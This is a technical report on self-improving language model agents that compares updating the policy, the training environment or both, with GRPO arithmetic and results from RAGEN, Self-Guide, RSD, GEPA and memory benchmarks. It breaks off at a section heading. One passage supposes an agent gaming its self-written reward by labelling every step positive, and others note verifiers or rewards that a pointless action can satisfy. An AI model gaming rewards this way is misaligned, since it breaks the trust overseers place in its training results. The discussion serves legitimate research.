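# Self-improving language model agents: adapting the policy, the training environment, or both

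## How an agent learns from its own attempts, and which parts can change

A language model agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory and tools it uses to act over several steps. To reschedule a meeting, for example, it might search a calendar, read the result, and then decide what to do next. A self-improving agent uses the record of its own attempts to do better on later ones, so it depends less on human-written demonstrations. Most of the public research dates from 2025 and 2026, and researchers disagree about what should change between attempts. Some change only the agent's weights, prompts or memory. Some keep the learning algorithm fixed and change the tasks, hints, rewards or simulators that the agent trains with. Others change both the agent and its training environment, adjusting each in response to the other.

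*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent self-evolving only if its own experience drives the change and the change persists. This definition excludes an agent that samples twenty answers to one question and keeps the best, because the agent starts the next question unchanged. *A Systematic Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such extra computation as "inference-based evolution". The stricter definition suits the subject better, because without a lasting change there is no learning to measure.

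### One task from start to finish

For example, an agent might be asked to move Tuesday's budget meeting to the first free hour on Thursday. It has two tools, one that lists a day's events and one that changes an event's time. Its first action is to list Thursday's events, and the resulting observation shows bookings from nine to eleven. Its next action is to move the meeting to eleven, and then it stops. The full record of actions and observations is a rollout, which many authors call a trajectory.

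A verifier, a program that checks whether the rollout achieved the task, now inspects the calendar's database. The reward is 1 if the budget meeting is at eleven on Thursday and no other event has moved, and 0 otherwise. An agent that listed Wednesday's events by mistake, saw an empty morning and booked nine o'clock gets 0, even if its last step looked sensible given what it had read.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can then adjust the model's weights to make the actions in rewarded rollouts more likely. Or the agent can save a note ("list the target day before moving an event") and read it before the next task, leaving the weights unchanged. Both change the policy, which here means the weights and stored text that determine the agent's next action. Gao and colleagues also define the policy this broadly, as model plus context. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*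 (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the model's internal parameters, but still treats growing memory as a way for an agent to evolve.

Gao and colleagues write one turn of the loop as $\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$. The strategy $f$ takes the current agent system $\Pi_j$, its rollout $\tau_j$ and the feedback $r_j$, and returns a new agent system, so only the agent changes. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, an August 2026 survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues, gives a more general version, $(A^{t+1}, E^{t+1}) = \Omega(A^t, E^t, \tau^t)$, in which the rule $\Omega$ returns a new environment $E$ along with the new agents $A$. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether letting $E$ change is worth the effort.

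### What can change in the environment, and what has to stay fixed

The learning environment is everything the agent encounters in training. Gao et al. and Li et al. both model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state (the calendar database), the agent's actions change that state, the agent sees only part of the result, and a reward function scores what happened. Researchers can change several parts of this structure.

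- Task selection changes which tasks from an existing pool the agent attempts, and how often. The calendar agent might get more requests with clashing appointments and fewer with an empty week.
- Task creation adds new tasks, such as finding an hour that suits two people. Each new task also needs a way to check the answer.
- Changes to observations and hints alter what the agent reads. A tool could return "no such event on Wednesday" in place of a bare error code, or the prompt could contain a hint that later training withdraws.
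- Changes to rewards alter how rollouts score. The agent could earn partial credit for listing the right day, or a trained reward model could score every step.
- Changes to simulated dynamics alter what follows from an action. A world model, which predicts how an environment will respond, could stand in for the calendar service and generate its replies.

The evaluation environment, unlike the learning environment, is the fixed set of tasks, tools and checks that researchers use to score the trained agent. The two are kept separate because training reward is almost impossible to interpret when the learning environment changes. If hints double the calendar agent's success rate in training, researchers can't tell from that figure whether the agent has learned anything. A careful study therefore leaves the evaluation environment unchanged when it alters the training side. *SEAL* (2026), a method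 that adapts a tool-use agent and its training environment together, runs all evaluations on the original benchmark environments and verifiers.

Five test suites recur in the evidence:

- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments; version 3 includes multi-turn tasks, and version 4 has tracks for web search and memory.
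- τ²-bench puts the agent in customer-service conversations with a simulated user, in retail, airline and telecom domains.
- AppWorld gives a coding agent a simulated world of everyday apps and people, which it operates by writing code.
- ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away.
- OSWorld sets open-ended tasks in real computer environments, where the agent works with ordinary desktop software.

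### Three approaches, and the cases on the border

A policy-only method changes the policy while the learning environment stays fixed. The calendar agent keeps receiving the same requests and tool messages, and the method aims only to help it learn more from each rollout.

An environment-only method contributes a changed learning environment. Despite the name, most of these methods still train the policy, but with a standard, unmodified algorithm. A minority keep the policy frozen. For example, researchers might rewrite a tool's error messages and measure how much better the same model does with them.

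Joint adaptation changes the policy and the learning environment in response to each other, and many authors call it co-evolution. Zong and colleagues use that word only when at least two units change, keep their changes, and continue to shape each other's development, so changing at the same time is not enough. Suppose a program adds one more participant to the calendar tasks after every thousand training steps, whatever the agent's results. The agent and its tasks both change, but the tasks follow a fixed schedule, so this is an environment-only method. If the program instead adds a participant only once the agent has mastered the current tasks, the agent and the tasks affect each other.

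Authors classify some systems quite differently, and they disagree most sharply about models that write their own tasks. In the Self-Challenging Agent, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model alternates between a challenger role, in which it writes tasks as executable code, and an executor role, in which it tries to solve them. The model then trains on the successful solutions. Zong and colleagues classify this as a change to the environment because the challenger does not take part in the task as an opponent or partner, so the tasks it writes are part of the conditions the executor faces. Gao and colleagues classify the same system as a change to the model. Xiang and colleagues also put it in their "model-centric" group, with R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two systems in which a model invents its own reasoning problems. However, their table lists R-Zero's core mechanism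 as co-evolution.

Surveys that agree on how these systems work can still classify them differently. A survey organized by what gets updated will list a change to the model, because training changes the weights of the model that solves the tasks, while one organized by what the solver faces will list a change to the environment, because the solver gets new tasks. Under the definitions above, the classification depends on whether the tasks respond to the agent's current results. A model that writes one large batch of tasks and then trains on them with a standard algorithm counts as an environment-only case. A model that keeps writing new tasks based on what it can now solve is adapting both, even though a single network writes and solves the tasks.

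Surveys also disagree about whether memory and tools belong to the agent or the environment. Zong and colleagues treat them as part of the agent's harness, the equipment around the model, and count changes to both the model and its harness as one agent evolving. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses a similar three-way division (the model adapts, the environment adapts, or both do) but places skills, memory and tools in the environment. Xiang and colleagues define memory and tools as components of the agent but discuss their improvement under "environment-centric" evolution. Adding a notebook of lessons from past failures is therefore a policy change in one survey and an environment change in another. This report counts stored text that the agent reads as part of the policy, including the notebook, and counts what a tool returns as part of the environment. Counts of successful "co-evolution" methods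 from different surveys can't be compared without checking what each survey includes.

### Why task difficulty matters to all three

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek then used it to train its R1 reasoning models (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares each result with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each result with the group's average reward.

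For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) A positive advantage pushes the policy toward the actions in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it away. In the basic form every token the model produced in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the calendar agent's correct first step shares the blame for a wrong last one.

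Now let rewards be 0 or 1, with $k$ successes in the group. The mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Substituting a reward of 1, and then a reward of 0, gives

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the step-by-step derivation, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) has an equivalent version in terms of the share of successes.

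Suppose the calendar agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. Each success gets $\sqrt{6/2} \approx 1.73$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{2/6} \approx -0.58$. The rarer outcome carries more weight per attempt, but the positive and negative totals cancel, since $2 \times 1.73 \approx 6 \times 0.58$. If only one attempt succeeded, it would get about 2.65.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and the same thing happens. Eight failures may contain eight instructive mistakes, but GRPO gets no reward signal from them. (The weights can still move a little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) includes the reminder that GRPO usually has a further term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which does not vanish along with the advantages. In many implementations,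 though, the code simply skips such a group, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).)

How often does this happen? If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At a success rate of 5% and eight rollouts, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8 \approx 0.663$, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. About 34% of groups are therefore mixed, containing both successes and failures, which matches the worked example in *Where Groups Split* (2026). At 50%, the chance that all eight fail or all eight succeed is 2 in 256, so about 99% of groups are mixed. According to *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of a mixed group peaks at a success rate of one half. With $G$ rollouts and a success rate of $p$, this probability is roughly $Gp$ for very hard tasks,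 so halving the success rate roughly halves the number of useful groups.

Mixed groups also differ in how large an update they produce. Averaging the advantages over a group shows that the reward-driven update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction that makes the successes more likely and the average direction that makes the failures more likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is built around this identity, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the large-group version, where the multiplier is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table below shows the values for groups of eight, with uniform groups counted as zero in the last column.

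| Success rate per attempt | Groups with both outcomes | Average multiplier $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 0.03 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 |

Other things being equal, a task with a 50% success rate moves the policy about four times as far per group as a task with a 5% success rate. The gap between the two directions also varies from task to task, but the multiplier depends only on difficulty.

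The formula assumes that all attempts in a group share one success rate, so it doesn't apply to the average over a whole task set. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, would not fix the problem. In the example with two successes, Dr. GRPO would give 0.75 to each success and −0.25 to each failure, but it would still give zero to every attempt when all eight agree.

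All three approaches can increase the share of mixed groups. A policy-only researcher can run larger groups. At a 5% success rate, 16 rollouts raise the mixed share to 56%, and 64 rollouts, eight times the original number, raise it to 96%. Another option is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples extra groups and discards the uniform ones, which adds some task selection to a nominally policy-only algorithm. A researcher who adapts the environment can raise the success rate itself. A hint that lifted a task from 5% to 20% would increase the mixed share from 34% to 83% with no extra rollouts, though the agent would have to work without the hint during evaluation.

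The symmetry in the table is one reason to adapt both the policy and the training environment, because very high success rates produce as few mixed groups as very low ones. When an agent improves from 50% to 95% on its training tasks, only 34% of its groups are mixed, so tasks that were well pitched at the start become less useful. Li and colleagues criticize fixed datasets in general on the same grounds: material that is too hard destabilizes training, and material that is too easy stops helping. Tasks that keep pace with the agent would avoid both problems. But a success rate near 50% does not prove that a task is worth learning from. A broken verifier that passed calendar changes at random half the time would also produce a 50% success rate, and 99% of its groups would be mixed.

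## The case for updating the policy alone

Updating the policy alone keeps the training environment fixed. The environment can still contain a broken verifier, but the fault doesn't change during training, so researchers need to find it only once. Training reward also stays easy to interpret, because if the calendar agent's success rate falls while the requests, tools and checks stay the same, the agent has got worse.

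A fixed environment has fewer parts that can fail. A task generator can write impossible tasks, and a trained reward model can drift away from what the verifier measures. Each also needs its own data, compute and checks. Fixing the environment also makes it easier to identify the source of a gain. When two agents train on the same tasks, with the same verifier, for the same number of steps, any difference in their scores comes from the learning method or from chance, which is why the number of runs matters.

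Agents that train on fixed tasks can still collapse, though, sometimes after a long stretch of steady improvement.

### Training on whole rollouts, and how it collapses

Much of the earlier reinforcement learning for language models maximized the expected reward of one response to one prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, moved the objective to the whole rollout. Their framework, StarPO, maximizes

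$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$ and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward over the rollout $\tau$. On each turn the model writes some reasoning and then one or more actions, and the environment returns a new state. The update itself still works token by token, so researchers can plug in either GRPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose second network, the critic, lets it give each token its own advantage.

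They tested this in four environments. Bandit is a one-turn choice between options with uncertain payoffs. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo. Frozen Lake is a grid to cross where moves have random outcomes, and WebShop is a simulated online store. The agents were small Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three environments and 3 billion for WebShop. Each batch held 16 rollouts from each of eight starting states, and training ran for 100 to 200 rounds. Every evaluation used the same 256 prompts per environment.

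On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved early and then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, though those trained with PPO peaked higher and collapsed later. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable, probably because random outcomes make it hard for PPO's critic to predict reward. Both algorithms worked on WebShop, probably because the model was already fairly good at shopping before training.

Wang and colleagues compared early and late rollouts and found that the Bandit agent at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might mean, but later repeated one fixed phrasing. They call this the "Echo Trap". Because the agent trains on its own output, a phrasing that earned reward early fills more of each new batch and is reinforced further, and the agent gradually stops exploring.

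They propose several warning signs. One is the standard deviation of reward across rollouts from the same start. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, it fell sharply at step 40, while average reward did not collapse until step 90. On Bandit, it reached its lowest point around step 70, before reward peaked at step 120. Another sign is entropy, or how spread out the model's predictions are, which declines smoothly in healthy runs and fluctuates in failing ones. The last is the gradient norm, the size of the update computed from a batch. It spiked at step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake, and recovery after a spike was unlikely.

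The numbers support caution about relying on these as alarms without more runs.

On Sokoban, the standard deviation and average of the reward fell together near step 10, so the standard deviation gave no warning. On Frozen Lake, the gradient spiked at the same step as the collapse. A falling standard deviation is also ambiguous because it can mean that nearly every rollout now succeeds, and the Frozen Lake agent was close to its best when the standard deviation fell.

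The remedy, StarPO-S, combines three changes. It trains only on the starting states whose rewards have the highest standard deviation, uses a critic, and sets separate upper and lower limits on how far one update can shift a token's probability. Filtering the starting states has the clearest measured effect. In the PPO runs on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse entirely. GRPO runs benefited only modestly. Wang and colleagues made 25% the default but warned that such a strict filter may not suit every task. With rewards of 0 or 1, the filter favors tasks with success rates near one half. This is a mild form of task selection, as in DAPO, but the pool of tasks and their scoring stay fixed.

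The same experiments revealed a problem that filtering does not address. Agents instructed to reason before acting often went back to choosing actions directly when reasoning earned no extra reward. When the reward depended only on success, some agents wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game.

### Reasoning that ignores the task

A year later, an overlapping team (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found a kind of collapse that entropy cannot detect, which they call template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. For example, the calendar agent might open every rollout with some version of "I will check the schedule and choose the best option", whether the request is to move a meeting or cancel one. The wording varies a great deal from one attempt to the next, so entropy stays high, but the reasoning has nothing to do with the request.

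An identity from information theory separates the two properties. If $X$ is what the agent has read and $Z$ is the reasoning it then writes,

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The total variety of reasoning, $H(Z)$, is the part that depends on the input, $I(X;Z)$, plus the variety that remains once the input is fixed, $H(Z \mid X)$. Entropy monitoring tracks $H(Z \mid X)$, which stays high in template collapse while $I(X;Z)$ falls toward zero.

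To estimate the missing term, the team takes each piece of reasoning in a batch and computes its probability under every prompt in the batch, using the same model. If the true prompt usually gives the highest probability, the reasoning depends on the input. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored its input would match the right one only 1.56% of the time. One version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. That correlation is moderate, so the measure is useful for spotting trouble but can't predict how a given run will end.

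Their explanation turns on a point from the GRPO arithmetic: the penalty for drifting from a reference model does not vanish when the advantages do. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from each source. The gradient from the task grew with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the entropy bonus was flat across all six. They also derive the bound

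$$|g_{\text{task}}(x)| \le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X = x)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A prompt on which every rollout earns about the same therefore does more than waste compute. It still moves the weights, in a direction that has nothing to do with that prompt, and enough of these updates wear away the differences in how the agent reasons about different tasks.

Their filter keeps the highest-variance prompts until they account for a set fraction of the batch's total variance. Suppose an agent attempts four calendar tasks, with eight rollouts each, and succeeds four, two, one and zero times. The sample variances are 0.286, 0.214, 0.125 and 0, which sum to 0.625. At a setting of 0.75, the filter needs a variance of at least 0.469. The first two tasks supply 0.5, so it drops the other two. A rule that kept the top 75% of tasks would also have kept the third. The team reports better performance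 and more input-dependent reasoning across planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. But the filter always drops tasks with no successes, so it protects training from the hardest tasks without helping the agent solve them.

### Rewards that the agent writes for itself

A policy-only researcher who wants a signal from those tasks has to find differences between rollouts that the verifier scores alike. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, get them from the agent. In their method, Self-Guide, the model pauses before each action, writes a short assessment of how the attempt is going, and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It then chooses the action with that assessment in view. For training, the labels become step rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the rollout's total is

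$$R(\tau; u) = R_{\text{env}}(\tau) + \lambda(u)\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward, $r_t$ is the reward from the label at step $t$, and $\lambda(u)$ sets how much the labels count at training stage $u$. One GRPO update then trains the assessments and the actions together.

Despite the paper's title, Self-Guide fits the policy-only approach fairly well. The tasks, the tools and the verifier never change, and the extra reward comes from text that the policy generates. Someone who counts every reward as part of the environment could reasonably call it joint adaptation.

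The weight $\lambda$ is zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps because an untrained agent judges itself badly. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back toward zero by step 80. The bonus is removed before training ends, leaving only the verifier's reward, because a bonus of this kind can change which behavior scores best. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, so an agent that labeled every step positive could collect 5 points from its own labels, compared with the 1 point that success typically earns.

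Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulator of school science experiments) and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent for plain GRPO, GRPO with written guidance but no extra reward, and the full method.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 → 81.3 → 89.8 | 42.6 → 49.3 → 52.1 | 32.0 → 49.2 → 56.3 |
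| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 → 91.4 → 96.9 | 59.3 → 62.6 → 65.0 | 71.9 → 77.3 → 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 → 92.2 → 95.3 | 64.0 → 72.5 → 75.4 | 65.6 → 76.6 → 80.5 |

The full method wins all nine comparisons, by 12.3 points on average. About two-thirds of that gain (8.2 points) comes from guidance without any extra reward, where the agent writes an assessment before it acts. This also makes it write more text per step than the plain GRPO agent. The self-written reward adds about four points. The paper doesn't report the number of runs per result, so the smallest differences, such as 77.3 versus 78.1, may be noise.

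The timing of the reward has a larger effect. In WebShop runs with the smallest model, using the full reward from the start gave 39.7%, below the 49.2% from guidance alone. Leaving out the final decline in the reward gave 53.2%, and the full schedule gave 56.3%. On ALFWorld, the researchers first trained the small model's guidance with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but using that guidance as a reward made later training unstable. They suggest that guidance learned from a fixed set of rollouts fits poorly once the policy's behavior changes.

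The fixed environment also let them check whether the guidance itself had improved. They froze the acting policy at step 40 and gave it guidance from the model as it stood at steps 10, 40 and 80. The success rate on WebShop was 18%, 25% and 27%, respectively. Neither the policy nor the shop had changed, so the improvement had to come from the guidance.

Before any training, the guidance made the agent more cautious about buying but no better at finding the right product. Among failed WebShop episodes, it cut the share with a premature purchase from 69.1% to 21.6%, but raised the share in which the agent kept repeating the same search from 17.5% to 67.8%.

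### Hindsight as a teacher

Another way to judge individual steps is in hindsight. When the calendar agent lists Wednesday's events by mistake, nothing looks wrong at the time, but the mistake is obvious once the rollout has ended with a clash on Thursday. *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its training signal from the difference between how a step looks at the time and how it looks afterwards.

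Their method, RSD, runs in rounds. In each round the agent attempts 200 tasks once each, and all the rollouts go into a growing bank. The same model then plays two roles. As the student, it sees only what the agent saw when it acted. As the teacher, it also sees four kinds of extra material: two successful rollouts from similar tasks, lessons that the model has summarized from past successes and failures, a reflection on the biggest mistake in the current rollout, and everything that happened after the step in question. The teacher does not write a better rollout. It goes through the student's own actions and gives its probabilities for each token, and training pulls the student toward those probabilities by minimizing

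$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(q(\cdot \mid h_{i,j}, c_i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{i,j})\right).$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the student's context before token $j$ of turn $i$, $c_i$ is the teacher's extra material, $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the gap between them. In the calendar example, the teacher would make "Thursday" more likely and "Wednesday" less likely in the first tool call, and the student would learn to prefer Thursday without the hindsight. GRPO would give every token in that rollout the same negative advantage.

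The results below are success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. For SearchQA, which tests question answering with a search tool, success means an exact match. Reflexion here means a second attempt after a written reflection.

| Test and model size | Base model | GRPO | Reflexion, two attempts | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 8B | 62.9 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 69.3 | 82.6 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
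| ScienceWorld, 8B | 15.6 | – | 17.8 | 23.4 |
| ScienceWorld, 14B | 12.9 | – | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| SearchQA, 8B | 35.4 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| SearchQA, 14B | 35.4 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

The headline 59.7% relative improvement is the 14B model's result on ScienceWorld, where its score rose 7.7 points from a low base. RSD performs similarly to GRPO, scoring about one point higher in three of the four comparisons and three points lower on ALFWorld with the larger model. However, RSD used one rollout per task where GRPO used eight, which is an advantage when rollouts are slow or expensive.

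Zhou and colleagues stress that the weight update uses no verifier rewards. This is true of the loss, but other parts of the method use success signals. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the environment's completion signal determines which past rollouts can serve as examples, the reflection prompt includes the outcome, and the teacher stops changing when benchmark performance drops. An agent therefore could not run the method as tested without some indication of whether it had succeeded.

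Results depend heavily on when the teacher stops updating. In a comparison with one seed per schedule, an 8B agent trained with a teacher frozen at the starting model peaked at 68.2% on ALFWorld and stayed there. With a teacher that followed the student every round, the agent reached 80.3% in round 7, then fell to 76.2%, 39.4% and finally 0%. The default schedule lets the teacher follow the student until performance first drops, then freezes the teacher at its best version. The collapse resembles the Echo Trap, in that a model learns from a copy of itself and both get worse together. A policy-only method can therefore still contain a teacher, reward or memory that changes with the agent, and here a changing teacher was enough to make training collapse even though the tasks stayed the same.

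Freezing everything also works poorly. After three rounds, an agent whose teacher kept using the examples and lessons from round 1 scored 59.7% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 67.9% when both were kept current. Updating only the lessons gave 69.0%.

### Changing the stored text and leaving the weights alone

The methods described so far all need access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models usually don't have. An agent can still improve with frozen weights if the text it reads improves. Shinn and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with Reflexion. After an attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

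Zhou and colleagues ran Reflexion with one, two and three attempts. The 8B model rose from 66.1% to 76.0% to 80.7% on ALFWorld, and from 12.9% to 17.8% to 20.9% on ScienceWorld. With three attempts, Reflexion beat their own trained agent in four of six settings and tied in a fifth. But the trained agent had only one attempt at each task, and some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, can't be undone by trying again. Repeated attempts also help a weak model less. In the Self-Guide experiments, Reflexion raised Qwen3-4B's ALFWorld success from 20.3% with ordinary prompting to 37.1%, while GRPO training raised it to 86.7%.

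GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, extends reflection from a single task to the prompts that an agent uses on every task. A language model reads records of past runs and proposes better instructions, and the search keeps the versions that score well. The paper's subtitle is *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*. The argument is that a written diagnosis of a failed run can carry much more information than a reward of 0, so the system should learn more from each rollout.

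In *NLPG*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a rival to GEPA on three of GEPA's tasks: multi-step question answering (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench) and checking claims against evidence (HoVer). With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 51.09% and NLPG 59.00%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a variant of GEPA averaged 59.43% and NLPG 63.33%. NLPG also beat the strongest baseline on every benchmark, and the baselines included GRPO, so in this comparison improving the text with frozen weights outperformed reinforcement learning. However, the same team developed the method and ran the comparison, and the three tasks involve short, fixed sequences of model calls, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has to take 50 steps in a household.

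NLPG is more selective about what it rewrites. It works on agents made of separate modules, such as one that writes search queries and one that composes the answer. After a failure, a critic model works backward from the answer through the modules that fed into it and writes a correction for each one at fault. A correction's score is the share of that module's evaluated runs that support it, multiplied by the critic's confidence. If 6 of 40 runs support adding a date to the search query and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the score is 0.12. NLPG adds the highest-scoring corrections to the module's instructions, but only if the new version does better on held-out examples. This check is worth copying because a plausible correction can easily be wrong.

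Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, attached 15 memory methods to the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared each with the model on its own. Memory helped most when the agent could not see its whole history. On multi-turn tool use with a 16,000-token context, the model succeeded 28.5% of the time alone and 43.0% with ReasoningBank, which stores strategies from past successes and failures. With 128,000 tokens, the best method added 8.5 percentage points, and several others did worse than no memory. Both gains come from the best of many methods at that context length, picked after the results were known, so someone choosing a method in advance should expect less. Two methods that compress the history fell below the baseline even at 16,000 tokens, probably because a summary loses the exact names and arguments that a later tool call needs.

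Which memory method an agent uses can matter more than whether it has a memory at all. In one group of 50 tool-use tasks, the model succeeded on 54% without a memory, 86% with ReasoningBank, and 14% with ACE. But ACE did best among the memory methods on difficult questions about newly supplied material.

Wang and colleagues conclude from those questions that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On the easy third, the model alone scored 52.1% and the best memory method 50.0%; on the hard third, the model alone scored 0.0% and ACE 13.0%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers sorted the material by the score of the model without memory. The model's zero on the hard third results from that sorting and can't go any lower, and some of its failures will have been bad luck that a second run might reverse. Good luck would likewise inflate the model's score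 on the easy third. The finding may well be true, but testing it requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from one of the methods being compared.

### Tasks the agent never solves

The main objection to updating the policy alone is that an agent in a fixed environment learns nothing from a task it never solves. Sampling larger groups of rollouts helps when successes are rare, but not when the success rate is 0%. The verifier also returns the same 0 whether the agent opened the wrong calendar or was one click from finishing. In SEAL's experiments, plain reinforcement learning levels off.

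Defenders reply that a failed rollout contains more information than its reward, and that better credit assignment can recover some of it by identifying more accurately which steps helped and which hurt. When Zhou and colleagues drew the lessons for RSD from failed rollouts alone, the 8B agent reached 72.6% on ALFWorld, against 69.4% with lessons from successes alone and 76.6% with both. The first two figures come from single runs, but the failures clearly contained some useful information.

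Another approach compares steps across different rollouts. Feng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEARL*, train an agent that builds its own small tools and stores them for reuse. Earlier step-level methods compared actions that different rollouts took in exactly the same state, which is rare in open-ended tasks. SEARL instead groups all the steps that use the same tool, adds up the discounted reward that followed each one, and normalizes within the group as GRPO does. A good search can then get credit even when the rollout as a whole fails, because the agent also earns small rewards for a valid plan, a correctly registered tool and a call that runs. These rewards have an obvious weakness, since a tool call can run perfectly and be pointless. (SEARL is also a borderline case here, because what the agent's new tools return is part of its environment.)

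Self-Guide goes furthest, because its labels can distinguish between eight rollouts that all failed. But GRPO's normalization makes this riskier than a bonus of 0.1 suggests. If all eight rollouts fail, and the labels sum to +0.1 in one and to zero in each of the others, dividing by the standard deviation gives that one rollout an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it were the only success in the group. When every attempt fails, the agent's assessment of its own work therefore determines the whole update. An accurate assessment lets the agent make progress on a task it has never solved, but a wrong one reinforces a mistake as strongly as a success, which helps to explain why turning the reward on too early did so much damage.

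More exploration helps when successes are rare but possible. Zhou and colleagues also sampled 16 attempts per task and trained the 8B model on the successful ones. ALFWorld rose from 62.9% to 71.6% and ScienceWorld from 15.6% to 20.8%, but SearchQA fell from 35.4% to 29.7%. RSD improved on ScienceWorld when a stronger model proposed changes to the rules for what the teacher sees, and changes were kept based on the environment's score. It rose from 23.4% to 27.5% with the 8B model and from 20.6% to 29.8% with the 14B model. These gains are useful, but the agent still fails at least seven in ten ScienceWorld tasks.

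Hindsight also depends on what the environment reveals. If the calendar tool returns only an error code for a bad request, the rollout, the reflection and the stored lesson can contain little more than that code and the agent's guesses about it. A clearer message would explain the error on the first attempt, but a policy-only method can't add one.

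## The case for adapting the environment alone

A researcher who controls the environment can replace a bare error code with a message that explains the mistake. Defenders of this approach argue that when rewards are rare and error messages are uninformative, an agent gains more from better feedback than from a better learning rule. A useful message changes what the agent tries next, whereas a learning rule can only reassign credit among actions it has already tried.

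The argument is strongest for long tasks, because the chances of passing each step multiply. Suppose the calendar agent must get past three obstacles to complete a request: a date format the tool rejects, an event it must look up by ID, and a room it must release first. If it gets past each obstacle 20% of the time with bare error codes, it completes 0.8% of its attempts, and about 6% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. If it gets past each one 70% of the time with clear messages, it completes 34% of its attempts, and about 97% of groups are mixed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a modest improvement in feedback can matter so much even when GRPO is unchanged.

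When rewards are rare, the usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent first imitates demonstrations by people or a stronger model. Good demonstrations of long tool-use tasks are scarce, and an agent may copy them without learning how the tools work. If the environment provides clear enough explanations of mistakes, the agent might not need demonstrations.

### Environment Tuning in four stages

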